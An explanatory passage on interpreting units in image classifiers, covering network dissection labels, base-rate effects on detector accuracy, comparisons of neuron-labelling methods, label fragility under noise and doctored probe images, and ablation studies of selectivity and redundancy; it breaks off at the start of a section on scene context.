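Gale and colleagues also tested units that network dissection had labelled "bus" in other networks. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 belong to one of three bus classes. VGG-16, trained on scenes, has seven such units in its last convolutional layer:

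| Unit | IoU for "bus" | Buses among the 100 photographs that activate it most |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 53 |
| 191 | 15% | 45 |
| 333 | 8% | 24 |
| 145 | 7% | 19 |
| 113 | 6% | 12 |
| 443 | 4% | 12 |
| 131 | 4% | 8 |

Gale and colleagues conclude that these units are somewhat sensitive to buses but not specific to them. Unit 191, for instance, has a mean activation of 131.9 on buses and 16.1 on other photographs, but it is at least slightly active on 64% of the others. Still, buses make up only 0.3% of the photographs, so 53 buses in the top 100 is far more than chance would produce. Some of the false alarms may actually show buses, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label and a bus in the background doesn't count.

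The table also gives some support for the IoU. In VGG-16, units with a higher IoU have more buses among their top photographs, and units that barely pass the 4% cut-off have few. This relation does not hold in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, where the best bus unit has an IoU of 11% but none of its top 100 photographs is in a bus class. This result is harder to dismiss, because the network was trained on the same kind of pictures.

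Another of their experiments tested whether people can name a unit from artificial images. For each unit, a generator made 100 images that activated it strongly, and participants judged whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of participants said yes for only 4.3% of the units in the last convolutional layer, compared with 59.3% of the output units, which were trained to match named classes. The 4.3% is not directly comparable with the 194 describable units out of 256, because participants here had to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, and this AlexNet had learned objects instead of scenes. A unit's name also depended on the method used to choose it. For one unit, participants saw dogs in the artificial images, and the photograph that activated it most showed a retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor".

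### The airplane unit and base rates

Unit 150 of VGG-16, the airplane unit, seems to point the other way. Its IoU is 9.0%, and with the threshold that Bau and colleagues chose, its balanced accuracy on ImageNet is 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of hit rate and specificity. It takes no account of how rare airplanes are, whereas the share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on it. If *h* is the hit rate, *s* the specificity and *π* the share of photographs that show airplanes, the share of correct alarms is

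$$\frac{h\,\pi}{h\,\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

The published figure is only the average of the hit rate and specificity, so suppose both are 85.6%. Take 100,000 photographs, 100 from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Two classes are airplanes, and the unit exceeds its threshold on 171 of their 200 photographs. It also exceeds the threshold on 14.4% of the other 99,800, or about 14,371. Airplanes therefore make up 171 of the 14,542 photographs on which the unit exceeds its threshold, or 1.2%.

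| Share of photographs that show airplanes | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 85.6% |
| 10% | 39.8% |
| 1% | 5.7% |
| 0.2% (ImageNet) | 1.2% |

So a unit can separate airplanes from other things quite well and still be wrong 98.8% of the times it is active. The exact figure depends on the assumed hit rate and specificity. If these are 75% and 96.2%, the balanced accuracy is the same, but the unit is right 3.8% of the times it is active.

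Balanced accuracy, the measure Bau and colleagues use, is (informedness + 1) / 2, so the Monarch unit's informedness of 0.82 is a balanced accuracy of 91%. The unit that Gale and colleagues chose to show that there are no object detectors therefore scores higher than the one that Bau and colleagues present as an airplane detector. The tests differ somewhat, because AlexNet was trained to recognize Monarchs, whereas VGG-16 had no airplane label in its training. Still, the two teams seem to disagree more about what to call units than about how units behave.

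Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as a detector is partly a matter of terminology. On the strictest view, a detector is active for every instance of its concept and for nothing else, and no hidden unit they examined qualifies. A more moderate view requires some threshold at which hits outnumber both misses and false alarms. At the published threshold, and with the split assumed above, unit 150 meets this standard when half the photographs show airplanes. On ImageNet it fails, with 84 false alarms for every hit. Its specificity would have to rise from 85.6% to 99.83% for false alarms to fall to the number of hits, even if no hits were lost.

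In the weakest sense, a detector is a unit whose activation is evidence for a concept. Unit 150 is a detector in this sense, since an airplane is about six times as likely when the unit is above its threshold as in a photograph picked at random. This is probably the sense that matters for a classifier, because later layers receive all 512 units of conv5_3 and can combine many weak pieces of evidence instead of relying on a single unit. But a person who sees a unit labeled "airplane" may well take the label in one of the stronger senses.

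### Labels with more than one concept

If a unit responds to several things, some of its false alarms may occur because the label is too narrow. A unit that responds to both cats and dogs will look imprecise under the label "cat". Mu and Andreas introduced compositional explanations in 2020 to deal with such cases. The method searches for logical combinations of concepts, such as "cat or dog", that match a unit responding to several unrelated concepts, called a polysemantic unit (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*). It still uses IoU as its score.

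Mu and Andreas also used their labels to make copy-paste images. They used the label of an influential unit to choose an object that should change the network's prediction, and pasting that object into a photograph did change it. This is a useful test of the label because, if the label were wrong, there would be no reason to expect the object to move the prediction in the intended direction.

MILAN, a later method, writes a short description, such as "top of a building", instead of choosing from a list. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, set out how it works. MILAN first collects the images that activate the unit most, together with masks of the active regions. Call this set *E*. It then looks for the description *d* with the highest value of

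$$\log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

The first term is high when *d* is a likely caption for the highlighted regions, and the second is high when people would write *d* about almost any unit. Subtracting the second term keeps vague phrases from being chosen merely because they are common. Two networks trained on human descriptions of units estimate the probabilities.

CLIP-Dissect uses a network that matches images with text, so it needs neither pixel annotations nor human descriptions of units. This gives it a much wider vocabulary than Broden's. On a ResNet-50, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* found that CLIP-Dissect identified concepts that network dissection missed, such as "birding", but also gave units abstract labels like "fostering" and "bibliographic". It is unclear what in a picture would count as "bibliographic", or how a rater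 could check that label.

Other methods are meant to cover more than the strongest activations. The clustered compositional explanations method divides a unit's range of activation into five bands and searches for a separate logical label for each. Linear Explanations give each concept a weight, as in "3 × dog + 2 × cat", so that the label predicts how active the unit is, as well as whether it is active. The weights come from class labels or from SigLIP, another network trained on images and text.

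Some of the newest methods rely on large language models. Describe-and-Dissect uses one to write a detailed description of a unit's top images. MAIA uses a language model that can look at top images, generate new ones and edit existing ones before it produces a label. In principle, this lets it test a possible label such as "dog" by removing the dog from a picture and measuring the unit again.

### Noise in the pictures

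These labels depend on the pictures used to produce them. Srivastava and colleagues added random noise to those pictures and labelled the units of VGG-16 again, without changing the network. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, is invisible to people, but it changed 28.7% of the MILAN descriptions and 6.1% of the network dissection labels in layer conv5_3. At a standard deviation of 0.05, it changed 41.8% of the descriptions and 17.6% of the labels.

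The study's abstract gives the result as "up to 28%" of units, which is the figure for MILAN. Network dissection is much less sensitive, perhaps because it adds up pixels over the whole dataset while MILAN depends on a small set of top images. The two methods' changes were also counted differently. Any new label counted as a change for network dissection, but a new MILAN description counted only if its similarity to the old one, measured automatically, fell below a cut-off. The researchers set this cut-off by reading 500 pairs of descriptions.

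Deliberate changes to the pictures did far more damage to the labels. The researchers adjusted the pixels of selected pictures to lower a unit's activation on its current concept and raise it on another. They altered fewer than 10% of the pictures and changed no pixel value by more than 4 out of 255. This changed the network dissection labels of 96% of the units they tested in conv5_3. When they aimed for a particular new label, they succeeded for 49%. After they altered 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 pictures, the label of unit 191, one of the bus units above, changed to bed. The new label had an IoU of 17%, higher than that of many ordinary labels.

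Labels for objects, parts, scenes and materials were easier to change than labels for colours and textures. Srivastava and colleagues worry that a developer could hide a biased unit from an auditor by supplying doctored pictures, and the attack does show that auditors should use their own pictures. It is weaker evidence that ordinary labels are wrong. The altered pictures do activate unit 191 on beds, so the new label correctly describes how the unit behaves on those pictures. Much of the fragility lies in the network, because tiny changes to a picture can redirect the network's activations. The random noise is more worrying for everyday use, since nobody designed it to mislead.

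### Tests of the labelling methods

Comparing methods requires a fair score, and many common scores are poor. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 of them. The researchers started with a label that fits a unit and damaged it in two ways. In one test they deleted half of the concept's marks at random, as if the label were too specific. In the other they added random marks until there were twice as many, as if the label were too general. A sound score should fall in both tests. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of units in both, on real units and on simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly.

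Only five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, the F1 score and the IoU. The share of top images that fit the label, which the human checks above used, never fell when the researchers added marks. (They call this share "recall" because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activation. Gale and colleagues call it "precision".) For example, if a unit is active only on cats and dogs, all its top images fit the label "animal", so that label gets a perfect score even though the unit is inactive on bears, monkeys and flamingos.

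Balanced accuracy also failed, falling for only 54% of real units when the researchers added marks. This is because, as in the airplane calculation, even a large number of wrong pictures is a small share of all the pictures without the concept when the concept is rare. The result weakens the 85.6% as evidence for the label "airplane", but not the 9.0%, because IoU passed. The low cut-off is still a separate problem, because a good measure can have a lenient pass mark.

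The researchers also tested the scores on units whose correct label is known, such as a classifier's output units, and measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones. On this measure, where 1 is a perfect ranking, correlation reached 0.88, the IoU 0.81 and the share of top images that fit the label 0.67.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore chose correlation for their 2025 crowd-sourced comparison of methods. It measures how well the presence of the concept predicts the unit's activation over all images, so both missed butterflies and false alarms lower the score. Computing it directly would require raters to look at every image, at a cost of about $600 per label. The researchers instead showed raters 90 images per label, favoring those most likely to affect the result, and corrected for the uneven sampling. With two raters per image, this cost $0.72 per label,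 or $720 for all 1,000 labels in the study. They also allowed for careless answers, because raters in a trial had been wrong 13% of the time.

They first scored eight methods automatically, with SigLIP in place of raters, and then put the best five to people. The units came from late layers of a ResNet-50 and of the vision transformer ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet. The human test covered 100 random units in each network. The table gives the average correlation when each method may use only one concept or description per unit:

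| Method | Automatic, ResNet-50 | Automatic, ViT-B/16 | Human raters, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (SigLIP) | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| MAIA | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| INVERT (picks the best class label) | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Network dissection | 0.12 | 0.03 | not tested |
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.02 | not tested |

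Linear Explanations came first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because only it, of the five methods, fits the whole range of activations. The methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones. Their descriptions were sometimes accurate and detailed, but varied more in quality from unit to unit and tended to fit only the strongest activations.

The researchers have a stake in the result, since they or their colleagues developed three of the five finalists, including the top two and Describe-and-Dissect, which came last. SigLIP supplied the winning labels and also scored the labels in the automatic test. The researchers used it in the human test too, to help choose the images and interpret the raters' answers. When they left SigLIP out of the interpretation, the scores fell but Linear Explanations stayed ahead in both networks, so its lead is probably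 real.

Network dissection's low scores don't transfer directly to units in scene classifiers. Broden contains few of the animal species that units in the late layers of ImageNet networks respond to, and Oikarinen and colleagues expect Broden-based methods to do better on lower layers or on networks trained on scenes. The tested units in the transformer also had only one value per image, which the researchers had to copy to every position to make a map, so the map lacked the location information that IoU relies on.

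Longer labels helped, but by uneven amounts. In the ResNet-50, compositional explanations scored only 0.14, compared with 0.12 for network dissection. In the transformer, Linear Explanations reached 0.35 using an average of about two concepts per unit. A correlation of 0.19 means that a label accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in a unit's activation, and 0.35 means about 12%. Rater errors lower the human scores somewhat, but even the best short label leaves most of the variation unexplained.

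The high scores in newer work need the same care. *LINE* (2026) scores its labels and those of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT by how well a unit's activation separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it. In the 2025 tests, this kind of score did not reliably fall when a label became too specific. In one of *LINE*'s own examples, it labels a unit in ViT-B/16 "killer whale", with a score of 0.95 out of 1, while CLIP-Dissect labels the same unit "figs", with a score of 1.00. The unit's activation is almost the same for both, 0.93 for killer whales and 0.91 for figs, so each label leaves out half of what is known about the unit despite its high score.

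## Removing units from a classifier

A unit that is active on beds may have no effect on how the network classifies a scene. To test whether it does, researchers ablate the unit by forcing its output to a fixed value, then run the same photographs through the network again. If fewer bedrooms get the right label, the network was using the unit. Two studies from 2018 seemed to conflict on whether selective units matter, in large part because they measured the effect of ablation differently.

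### Choices in an ablation

Ablating a unit in conv5_3 of VGG-16 replaces all 196 values of its activation map, usually with zero. Later layers already receive zero from the unit wherever it isn't active. Some researchers set the unit's weights to zero instead of its output. This gives the same result in a plain network, but batch normalization can add a constant afterwards, making the output nonzero.

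The main alternative to setting a unit to zero is setting it to its mean activation. Zero may be an unusual value for a unit that is nearly always active, so the damage could come from the unusual value rather than the missing information. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, compared the two methods in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Clamping units to their mean was significantly more damaging than clamping them to zero, so they used zero in all their other experiments. This is probably because many units are at zero most of the time, and clamping them to their mean sends later layers a faint signal for every picture, which those layers seldom receive otherwise.

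Other networks behave differently. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, studied fully connected networks and found a few cases where replacing a unit's output with its mean did slightly less damage than setting it to zero. Researchers generally regard zero as the harsher choice in language models. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that because all parts of a transformer read from and write to one shared stream, a sudden zero can give later parts inputs outside their normal range.

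*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for a language model and repeats its main experiments with the mean. Other options include resampling, which gives the unit the value it has on some other input, and the constant in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), which is chosen to keep the model's error as low as possible. The classifier experiments in this section mostly use zero. The CIFAR-10 comparison supports this choice for convolutional networks, but it covers only one small dataset.

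Researchers also have to decide whether to retrain the network after the ablation. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed a quarter of the filters from one layer of VGG-19, a 19-layer relative of VGG-16. One pass through the training photographs brought the network back to within a percentage point of its original top-five accuracy. They kept removing filters and retraining until about 80% of the layer was gone, and the network still recovered to within four points. Accuracy after retraining therefore measures what the remaining units can learn to do, so researchers have to test the network without retraining to find out what it was using.

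The last two choices are how many units to remove at once and whether to measure overall accuracy, across photographs of every class, or single-class accuracy, for one class at a time.

### Selectivity and average accuracy

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know why some networks do well on new pictures while others only memorize their training set. They trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. Then they removed more and more units in random order and tracked accuracy on the training pictures. Networks that had memorized lost accuracy after fewer removals. This held for a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

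They suspect that a network with no pattern to exploit has to use more of its capacity, so a random removal is more likely to hit something it depends on. Adding random noise to all units at once also hurt the memorizing networks more, so the result holds for directions as well as single units.

The same relation appeared among networks trained on correct labels. Of 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same design, the five that did best on new pictures withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to removal had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

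Networks trained with batch normalization were also more robust than those trained without it. Dropout helped only until the share of units removed exceeded the share it had switched off during training. The researchers suggest that a network can withstand dropout by copying information to just enough other units.

To see whether the most class-specific units are the ones a network depends on, Morcos and colleagues gave each unit a class selectivity:

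$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here *μ*<sub>max</sub> is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and *μ*<sub>−max</sub> is its mean activation over all other classes. A unit's activation for a picture is the average of its activation map. A unit that is equally active for every class scores 0, and a unit active for only one class scores 1. Bus unit 191, with its mean activations of 131.9 and 16.1, would score 0.78 if the three bus classes are counted as one, although it is at least slightly active on most other photographs.

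They then removed one unit at a time and measured how much the network's error on test pictures rose. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this rise in error was -0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. The correlation was close to zero (0.095) in the digit network, and in the ImageNet network removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. Nearly all of the negative correlation came from early layers, and in later layers selectivity was unrelated to the rise in error.

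Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance and might even harm a network. They warned that explaining networks through their most selective units could mislead. They also noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. This distinction matters because in an experiment by Ukita, mentioned in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), removing units selective for edge orientation hurt accuracy more than removing units with little such selectivity.

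The number of classes also affects the score. If a unit is equally active for *k* of *C* classes and inactive for the rest, its selectivity is (*C* − *k*) / (*C* + *k* − 2).

| Classes that activate the unit | Selectivity with 10 classes | Selectivity with 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| 100 | – | 0.57 |

A bed unit that is active for five kinds of bedroom would look almost perfectly selective in a scene classifier, but a unit shared by five classes in a CIFAR-10 network would look unselective, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. A correlation measured on CIFAR-10 may therefore not carry over to networks with hundreds of classes.

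### The bed unit

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the ablations and measured accuracy for each class separately. Their main example is unit 115 in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on the 365 scene classes of Places. The image regions that activate it most show beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for "youth hostel" and 15 points for "bedroom".

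Both results are correct. Every class has the same number of test photographs, so overall accuracy is the average of the 365 single-class accuracies. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers that average by 23 / 365, or 0.06 points. The 15-point loss for bedrooms lowers it by another 0.04. Even if accuracy on one class fell from 100% to zero, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.27 points.

Zhou and colleagues tested on 200 photographs per class, or 73,000 in all, so a fall of 0.2 points is a net loss of about 146 correct answers. About half of that loss came from two of the 365 classes, youth hostels (46) and bedrooms (30).

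Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points and also hurt "fountain" and "hot spring". In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a unit for signs on a white background mattered most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, more than half of the units each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed. No single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

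Like the earlier work, Zhou and colleagues found that removing selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing other units. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class. A unit's IoU with a concept also predicted this loss, though less strongly. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights best predicted the loss in overall accuracy. Engineers often use this sum to choose which units to delete when shrinking a network. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) tests whether larger individual weights matter more, as this practice assumes.

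### How much does picking the worst class exaggerate?

Accuracy will fall in the worst-affected of 365 classes even if removing a unit has no particular effect on any class. Suppose that the removal changes the network's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 5% of photographs, equally often in each direction and regardless of class. A class with 200 photographs then has about 10 changes, and in some classes losses will outnumber gains by chance. The difference between losses and gains has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2 photographs, which is 1.6 points of accuracy. The largest of 365 such differences is typically about 2.9 standard deviations, or 4.6 points.

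| Photographs whose answer changes between right and wrong | Standard deviation for one class | Expected loss in the worst of 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 points | 2.9 points |
| 5% | 1.6 points | 4.6 points |
| 10% | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| 20% | 3.2 points | 9.3 points |

Chance alone can't explain the worst class's 23-point loss when the bed unit is removed, because about 245 answers would have to change in a class of only 200 photographs. Even a 10-point loss by chance would require changes on nearly a quarter of all photographs, which is hard to believe for one unit out of 256. The measured loss may still be larger than the real one, because bad luck makes a class more likely to come out worst. For example, a class that really lost 20 points might show a loss of 22 or 23. If 5% of answers change, this exaggeration should be a few points at most.

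The problem is worse for ImageNet, where the test set has 1,000 classes with 50 photographs each. With the same 5% of changes, the worst class would lose about 10 points by chance. A 10-point loss is therefore weak evidence that the unit is specialized, unless the class also fits what the unit responds to.

Zhou and colleagues have better evidence that the losses are real. If the losses were noise, some classes should gain about as much as others lose, but the gains were slight. The class that lost most was also predictable. The researchers trained a simple classifier on units from three AlexNets to predict the worst-hit class from how well each unit matched various concepts. On units from two other AlexNets, it was right 38.7% of the time, compared with 0.27% for random guessing. That baseline is somewhat low, since some classes may be hit worst more often than others, but noise would not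 be predictable at all.

The researchers also removed several units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy for a given class. Averaged over all classes, removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. The comparison is slightly biased because the researchers selected the other units for their effect on accuracy, but the gap is too wide for this to explain it.

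Removing units also did more damage to particular classes than removing random directions in the same layer.

The way a network is trained affects how much a class can depend on one unit. Zhou and colleagues switched off half the units of the last convolutional layer at random during training. Overall accuracy was two points lower, far fewer units in the layer matched concepts, and removing any one of them did not greatly reduce accuracy on any class. Units in the layer below partly compensated by becoming more important for particular classes. In the 2017 dissection study, networks trained with dropout had more object units, but the usual AlexNet applies dropout only to its fully connected layers. Batch normalization also reduced the accuracy lost when single units were removed, consistent with earlier findings by Morcos and colleagues.

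### Four units for a ski resort, and then twenty

In a larger test on VGG-16 in their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed each of the 512 units in conv5_3 in turn and ranked them by how much each removal lowered accuracy on a given class. They ranked the units using training photographs, then removed the top-ranked units and measured the effect using photographs held back from training. Chance effects in the first set don't carry over to the second, so this avoids most of the exaggeration described above.

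For "ski resort", the four most important units match snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the results of removing these units, and then larger groups, without retraining.

| Units of conv5_3 left in the network | "Ski resort" against all other classes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
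| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

Removing the 20 units, about 4% of the layer, leaves the network barely better than chance at separating ski resorts from other scenes, though it classifies scenes in general almost as well as before. With only those 20 units left, it keeps most of its ability to recognise ski resorts but loses nearly all of it for other scenes. Its accuracy over all classes is then 2.1%, equivalent to recognising every photograph in about eight of the 365 classes and none in the rest.

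The researchers repeated the experiment for every class, with a new set of 20 units each time. When they removed a class's 20 most important units, accuracy on that class fell to 53.0% on average. When they kept only those 20, it was on average 3.6 points lower than in the complete network. Ski resorts are therefore typical. The averages are more reliable than the ski resort result, because Places365 has only 100 validation photographs per class, so each ski resort that the network misses changes the two-way score by half a point.

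The two columns of the table use different tests. The two-way test of one class against all the rest measures balanced accuracy, as in the earlier test of the airplane unit. Ski resorts make up only 0.27% of the photographs, so a network that never recognised one would have an ordinary accuracy of 99.7% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

A score of 81.4% means that the network recognises about 63% of ski resorts, not 81.4%, if we assume that it counts a photograph as a ski resort only when that is its top-ranked label, and that it almost never does so by mistake. The hit rate is then twice the score minus one. Under the same assumptions, removing the top four units cuts the hit rate by more than half, to 28%, and removing the top 20 cuts it to 7%.

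The test is less informative about the network with only 20 units. A score of 77.7% could come from a hit rate of 90% and a specificity of 65.4%. On the validation set, that network would correctly identify 90 ski resorts and raise about 12,600 false alarms. The score therefore shows that the 20 units carry most of the evidence that separates ski resorts from an average scene, but not that the network could use them alone to find ski resorts in a realistic collection. With only those units, it may be poor at distinguishing ski resorts from other snowy places.

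The 20 units also help the network recognize scenes other than ski resorts. If the hit rate for ski resorts falls from 63% to 7%, that accounts for 0.15 of the 0.7 points lost in overall accuracy, and the rest of the loss falls on other classes. A unit for snow or trees presumably helps with many scenes, and different classes depend on overlapping sets of units.

For each unit, Bau and colleagues also counted the classes for which it was one of the four most important units. Four units for each of 365 classes makes 1,460 places, so the 512 units averaged about three classes each. Units important to many classes matched concepts better, as measured by IoU, than units important to one class or none. Most of the important units were also more active for the classes that depended on them, so they mainly served as evidence for a class rather than against it.

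One explanation is that a concept such as "tree" helps with so many decisions that training produces a unit that closely matches it. But part of the effect may come from the measurement. Trees and buildings appear in many scenes and are on the list of concepts. A pattern that matters for one scene may not be on the list, and its unit would then get a low IoU.

The finding also helps explain why the two 2018 studies seemed to conflict. A unit that closely matches trees can have low class selectivity because trees appear in many classes, so low selectivity doesn't mean that a unit has no clear meaning.

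### Can networks do without selective units?

Ablation removes units from a network that has already learned to work with all of them. Leavitt and Morcos argue that it therefore can't show whether selective units are worth having, or whether a network needs to learn them. If a person who has always written with their right hand breaks it, we learn how much they relied on that hand, but not whether they could have learned to write with the left.

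Instead of removing units, Leavitt and Morcos changed how selective they became during training. They added a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat{y}_c \; - \; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first part is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. In the second part, *μ*<sub>SI</sub> is the class selectivity of the units, averaged within each layer and then across layers. Training lowers selectivity when *α* is negative and raises it when *α* is positive. The researchers trained 20 networks for each setting.

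For a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small pictures in 200 classes, reducing selectivity improved test accuracy up to a point. With *α* at −1, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and test accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. With *α* at −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the extra term. Accuracy fell below that level only when selectivity was about 0.10 or lower.

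On CIFAR-10, lowering selectivity did not improve accuracy, but it did little harm. A ResNet-20 had the same accuracy with 2.5 times less selectivity and lost about two points with 20 times less. A version of VGG-16 lost half a point with five times less selectivity.

Even the smallest increase in selectivity lowered accuracy in the ResNet-18, and with *α* at 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. The results were similar when the researchers applied the extra term only to the first three or last three layers. This suggests that the harm didn't come only from forcing early layers, which usually have general features, to respond to single classes.

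A network could also satisfy the extra term by spreading a class over many units, so that a direction is selective even though no single unit is. The researchers looked for the most selective directions in each layer and found that these became less selective too. However, in the last two convolutional layers, the network still had selective directions, and the highest selectivity the researchers could find hardly depended on *α*. These layers come just before the output, where the network has to separate the classes, and they are also where Bau and colleagues found most object units in VGG-16.

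The experiment is good evidence that networks can classify well with much less class selectivity in their units than they normally learn. It does not contradict the ski resort result, which concerns what an ordinary network learns to depend on. Leavitt and Morcos also didn't label their networks' units with concepts. A low-selectivity network may still have units for trees and snow, since these appear in images from many classes.

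### Redundancy

Leavitt and Morcos raise a second objection to ablation. If several units carry the same information, removing any one of them may do no harm, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the information is unimportant.

Meyes and colleagues tested pairs of units in a small network for handwritten digits with 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing one of these units lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, while removing another lowered it by only 1.4. For one pair, the network still recognised more than half of the sixes after either unit was removed alone, but failed on those same sixes after both were removed. Each unit could apparently compensate for the loss of the other. Removing a different pair improved accuracy on fives by 5.2 points, more than the combined improvement of 3.1 and 0.5 points from removing the two units separately.

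Amjad and colleagues removed units in larger groups. They ranked the units by mutual information, which here measures how much a unit's activity reduces uncertainty about the class. When they ranked all units of a network together, removing the least informative ones could do more harm than removing units at random, which agrees with the findings of Morcos and colleagues. But when they ranked the units in each layer separately, removing the most informative ones generally did the most harm.

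The two results are consistent because layers differ. Units in later layers had more information about the class, but many of them had the same information, so the network could lose some without much damage. Units in the first layer had little information individually, but all later layers depended on them. Comparing units across layers therefore makes informative units look unimportant. Amjad and colleagues call this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

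The paradox explains only part of the earlier result. When Morcos and colleagues looked at layers separately, they still found a negative relation in early layers but none in later ones. Their CIFAR-10 networks were convolutional and used batch normalization. Amjad and colleagues studied only fully connected networks and found that the relation was weak in those with batch normalization. They also removed many units at a time, which can reveal a dependence that single removals miss.

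One of their CIFAR-10 networks illustrates redundancy. Its third hidden layer had about 70 active units out of 250. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify, while removing all the others changed almost nothing. In the fourth layer, they had to remove the 250 most informative units before the network could no longer classify, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. Any one of these units would seem unimportant if removed alone.

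Removing a unit can do damage even if the unit is redundant. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes redundant units from prunable ones. A unit is prunable if removing it leaves the network's answers nearly unchanged. It is redundant if its activity is a weighted sum of the activities of other units in the layer, so that the network could be rebuilt without it.

If a classifier does much worse after we remove a unit, the trained network depends on that unit, but other units may have the same information. Suppose two units always have the same activation *u*, and the next layer multiplies one by 5.5 and the other by −4.5. Together they contribute *u*. If we remove the first, the contribution becomes −4.5*u*, which may make the answer wrong even though the second unit has the same information. A single unit with a weight of 1 could replace both.

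Casper and colleagues found both prunable and redundant units in trained networks. As they made ResNet-18 networks wider, the number of prunable units grew faster than the networks, while redundancy grew at about the same rate as the networks. In AlexNets, the starting weights affected which kind became more common. The effect of removing one unit can therefore depend on the network's width and starting weights, even if accuracy is the same.

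Recent studies report both specialization and redundancy. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) removed 26 units that an audio network used for both classical music and jazz. This did more harm than removing random units, much as in the scene classifier. Accuracy for country and pop rose, perhaps because the network had relied too heavily on the 26 units and mistaken some country and pop songs for other genres. Zhou et al. and Meyes et al. also found that accuracy rose for some classes when they removed units.

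*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found much smaller effects in a classifier of aircraft. It used a sparse autoencoder, an added network that represents a layer's activations using a few features from a large learned set. The researchers suppressed eight selected features one at a time, across the whole image. On average, the correct class's score before the softmax fell by 0.098, and its lead over the strongest competitor fell by 0.113. A fall of 0.113 lowers the odds of the correct class against that competitor by about 11%, but the probability of the correct class changed by less than 0.001. Suppressing random features had almost no effect, so the selected features did contribute to the answer, but no single one was necessary.

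## Context in image classification

VGG-16 fails to recognize most ski resorts when its snow, mountain, house and tree units are switched off. This doesn't show reliance on context, because snow and mountains are part of a ski resort rather than its surroundings. Snow is context for a snowmobile. Most photographs of snowmobiles show snow, but a network that relies on it will miss a snowmobile in a garage.

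We can't tell the two cases apart by ablation. In either case, setting a snow unit to zero would lower accuracy on one class, which would show only that the network uses the unit for that class. Whether the network should use it depends on what the class name means. To study context in object classifiers, we therefore need either people to judge which units respond to the object itself, or pictures in which the object and its surroundings no longer match.

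### Simplifying a bedroom

In their 2014 paper, Zhou and colleagues measured how much of a photograph their network needed to recognize the scene. They divided a correctly classified picture into segments, then repeatedly removed the segment whose removal lowered the correct class's score the least, until the network's answer became wrong. The remaining segments are roughly the minimum that the network needs to name the scene.

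They also ran the procedure on photographs in which people had outlined the objects, so that they could count which objects survived.

| Scene | Share of simplified pictures that kept the object |
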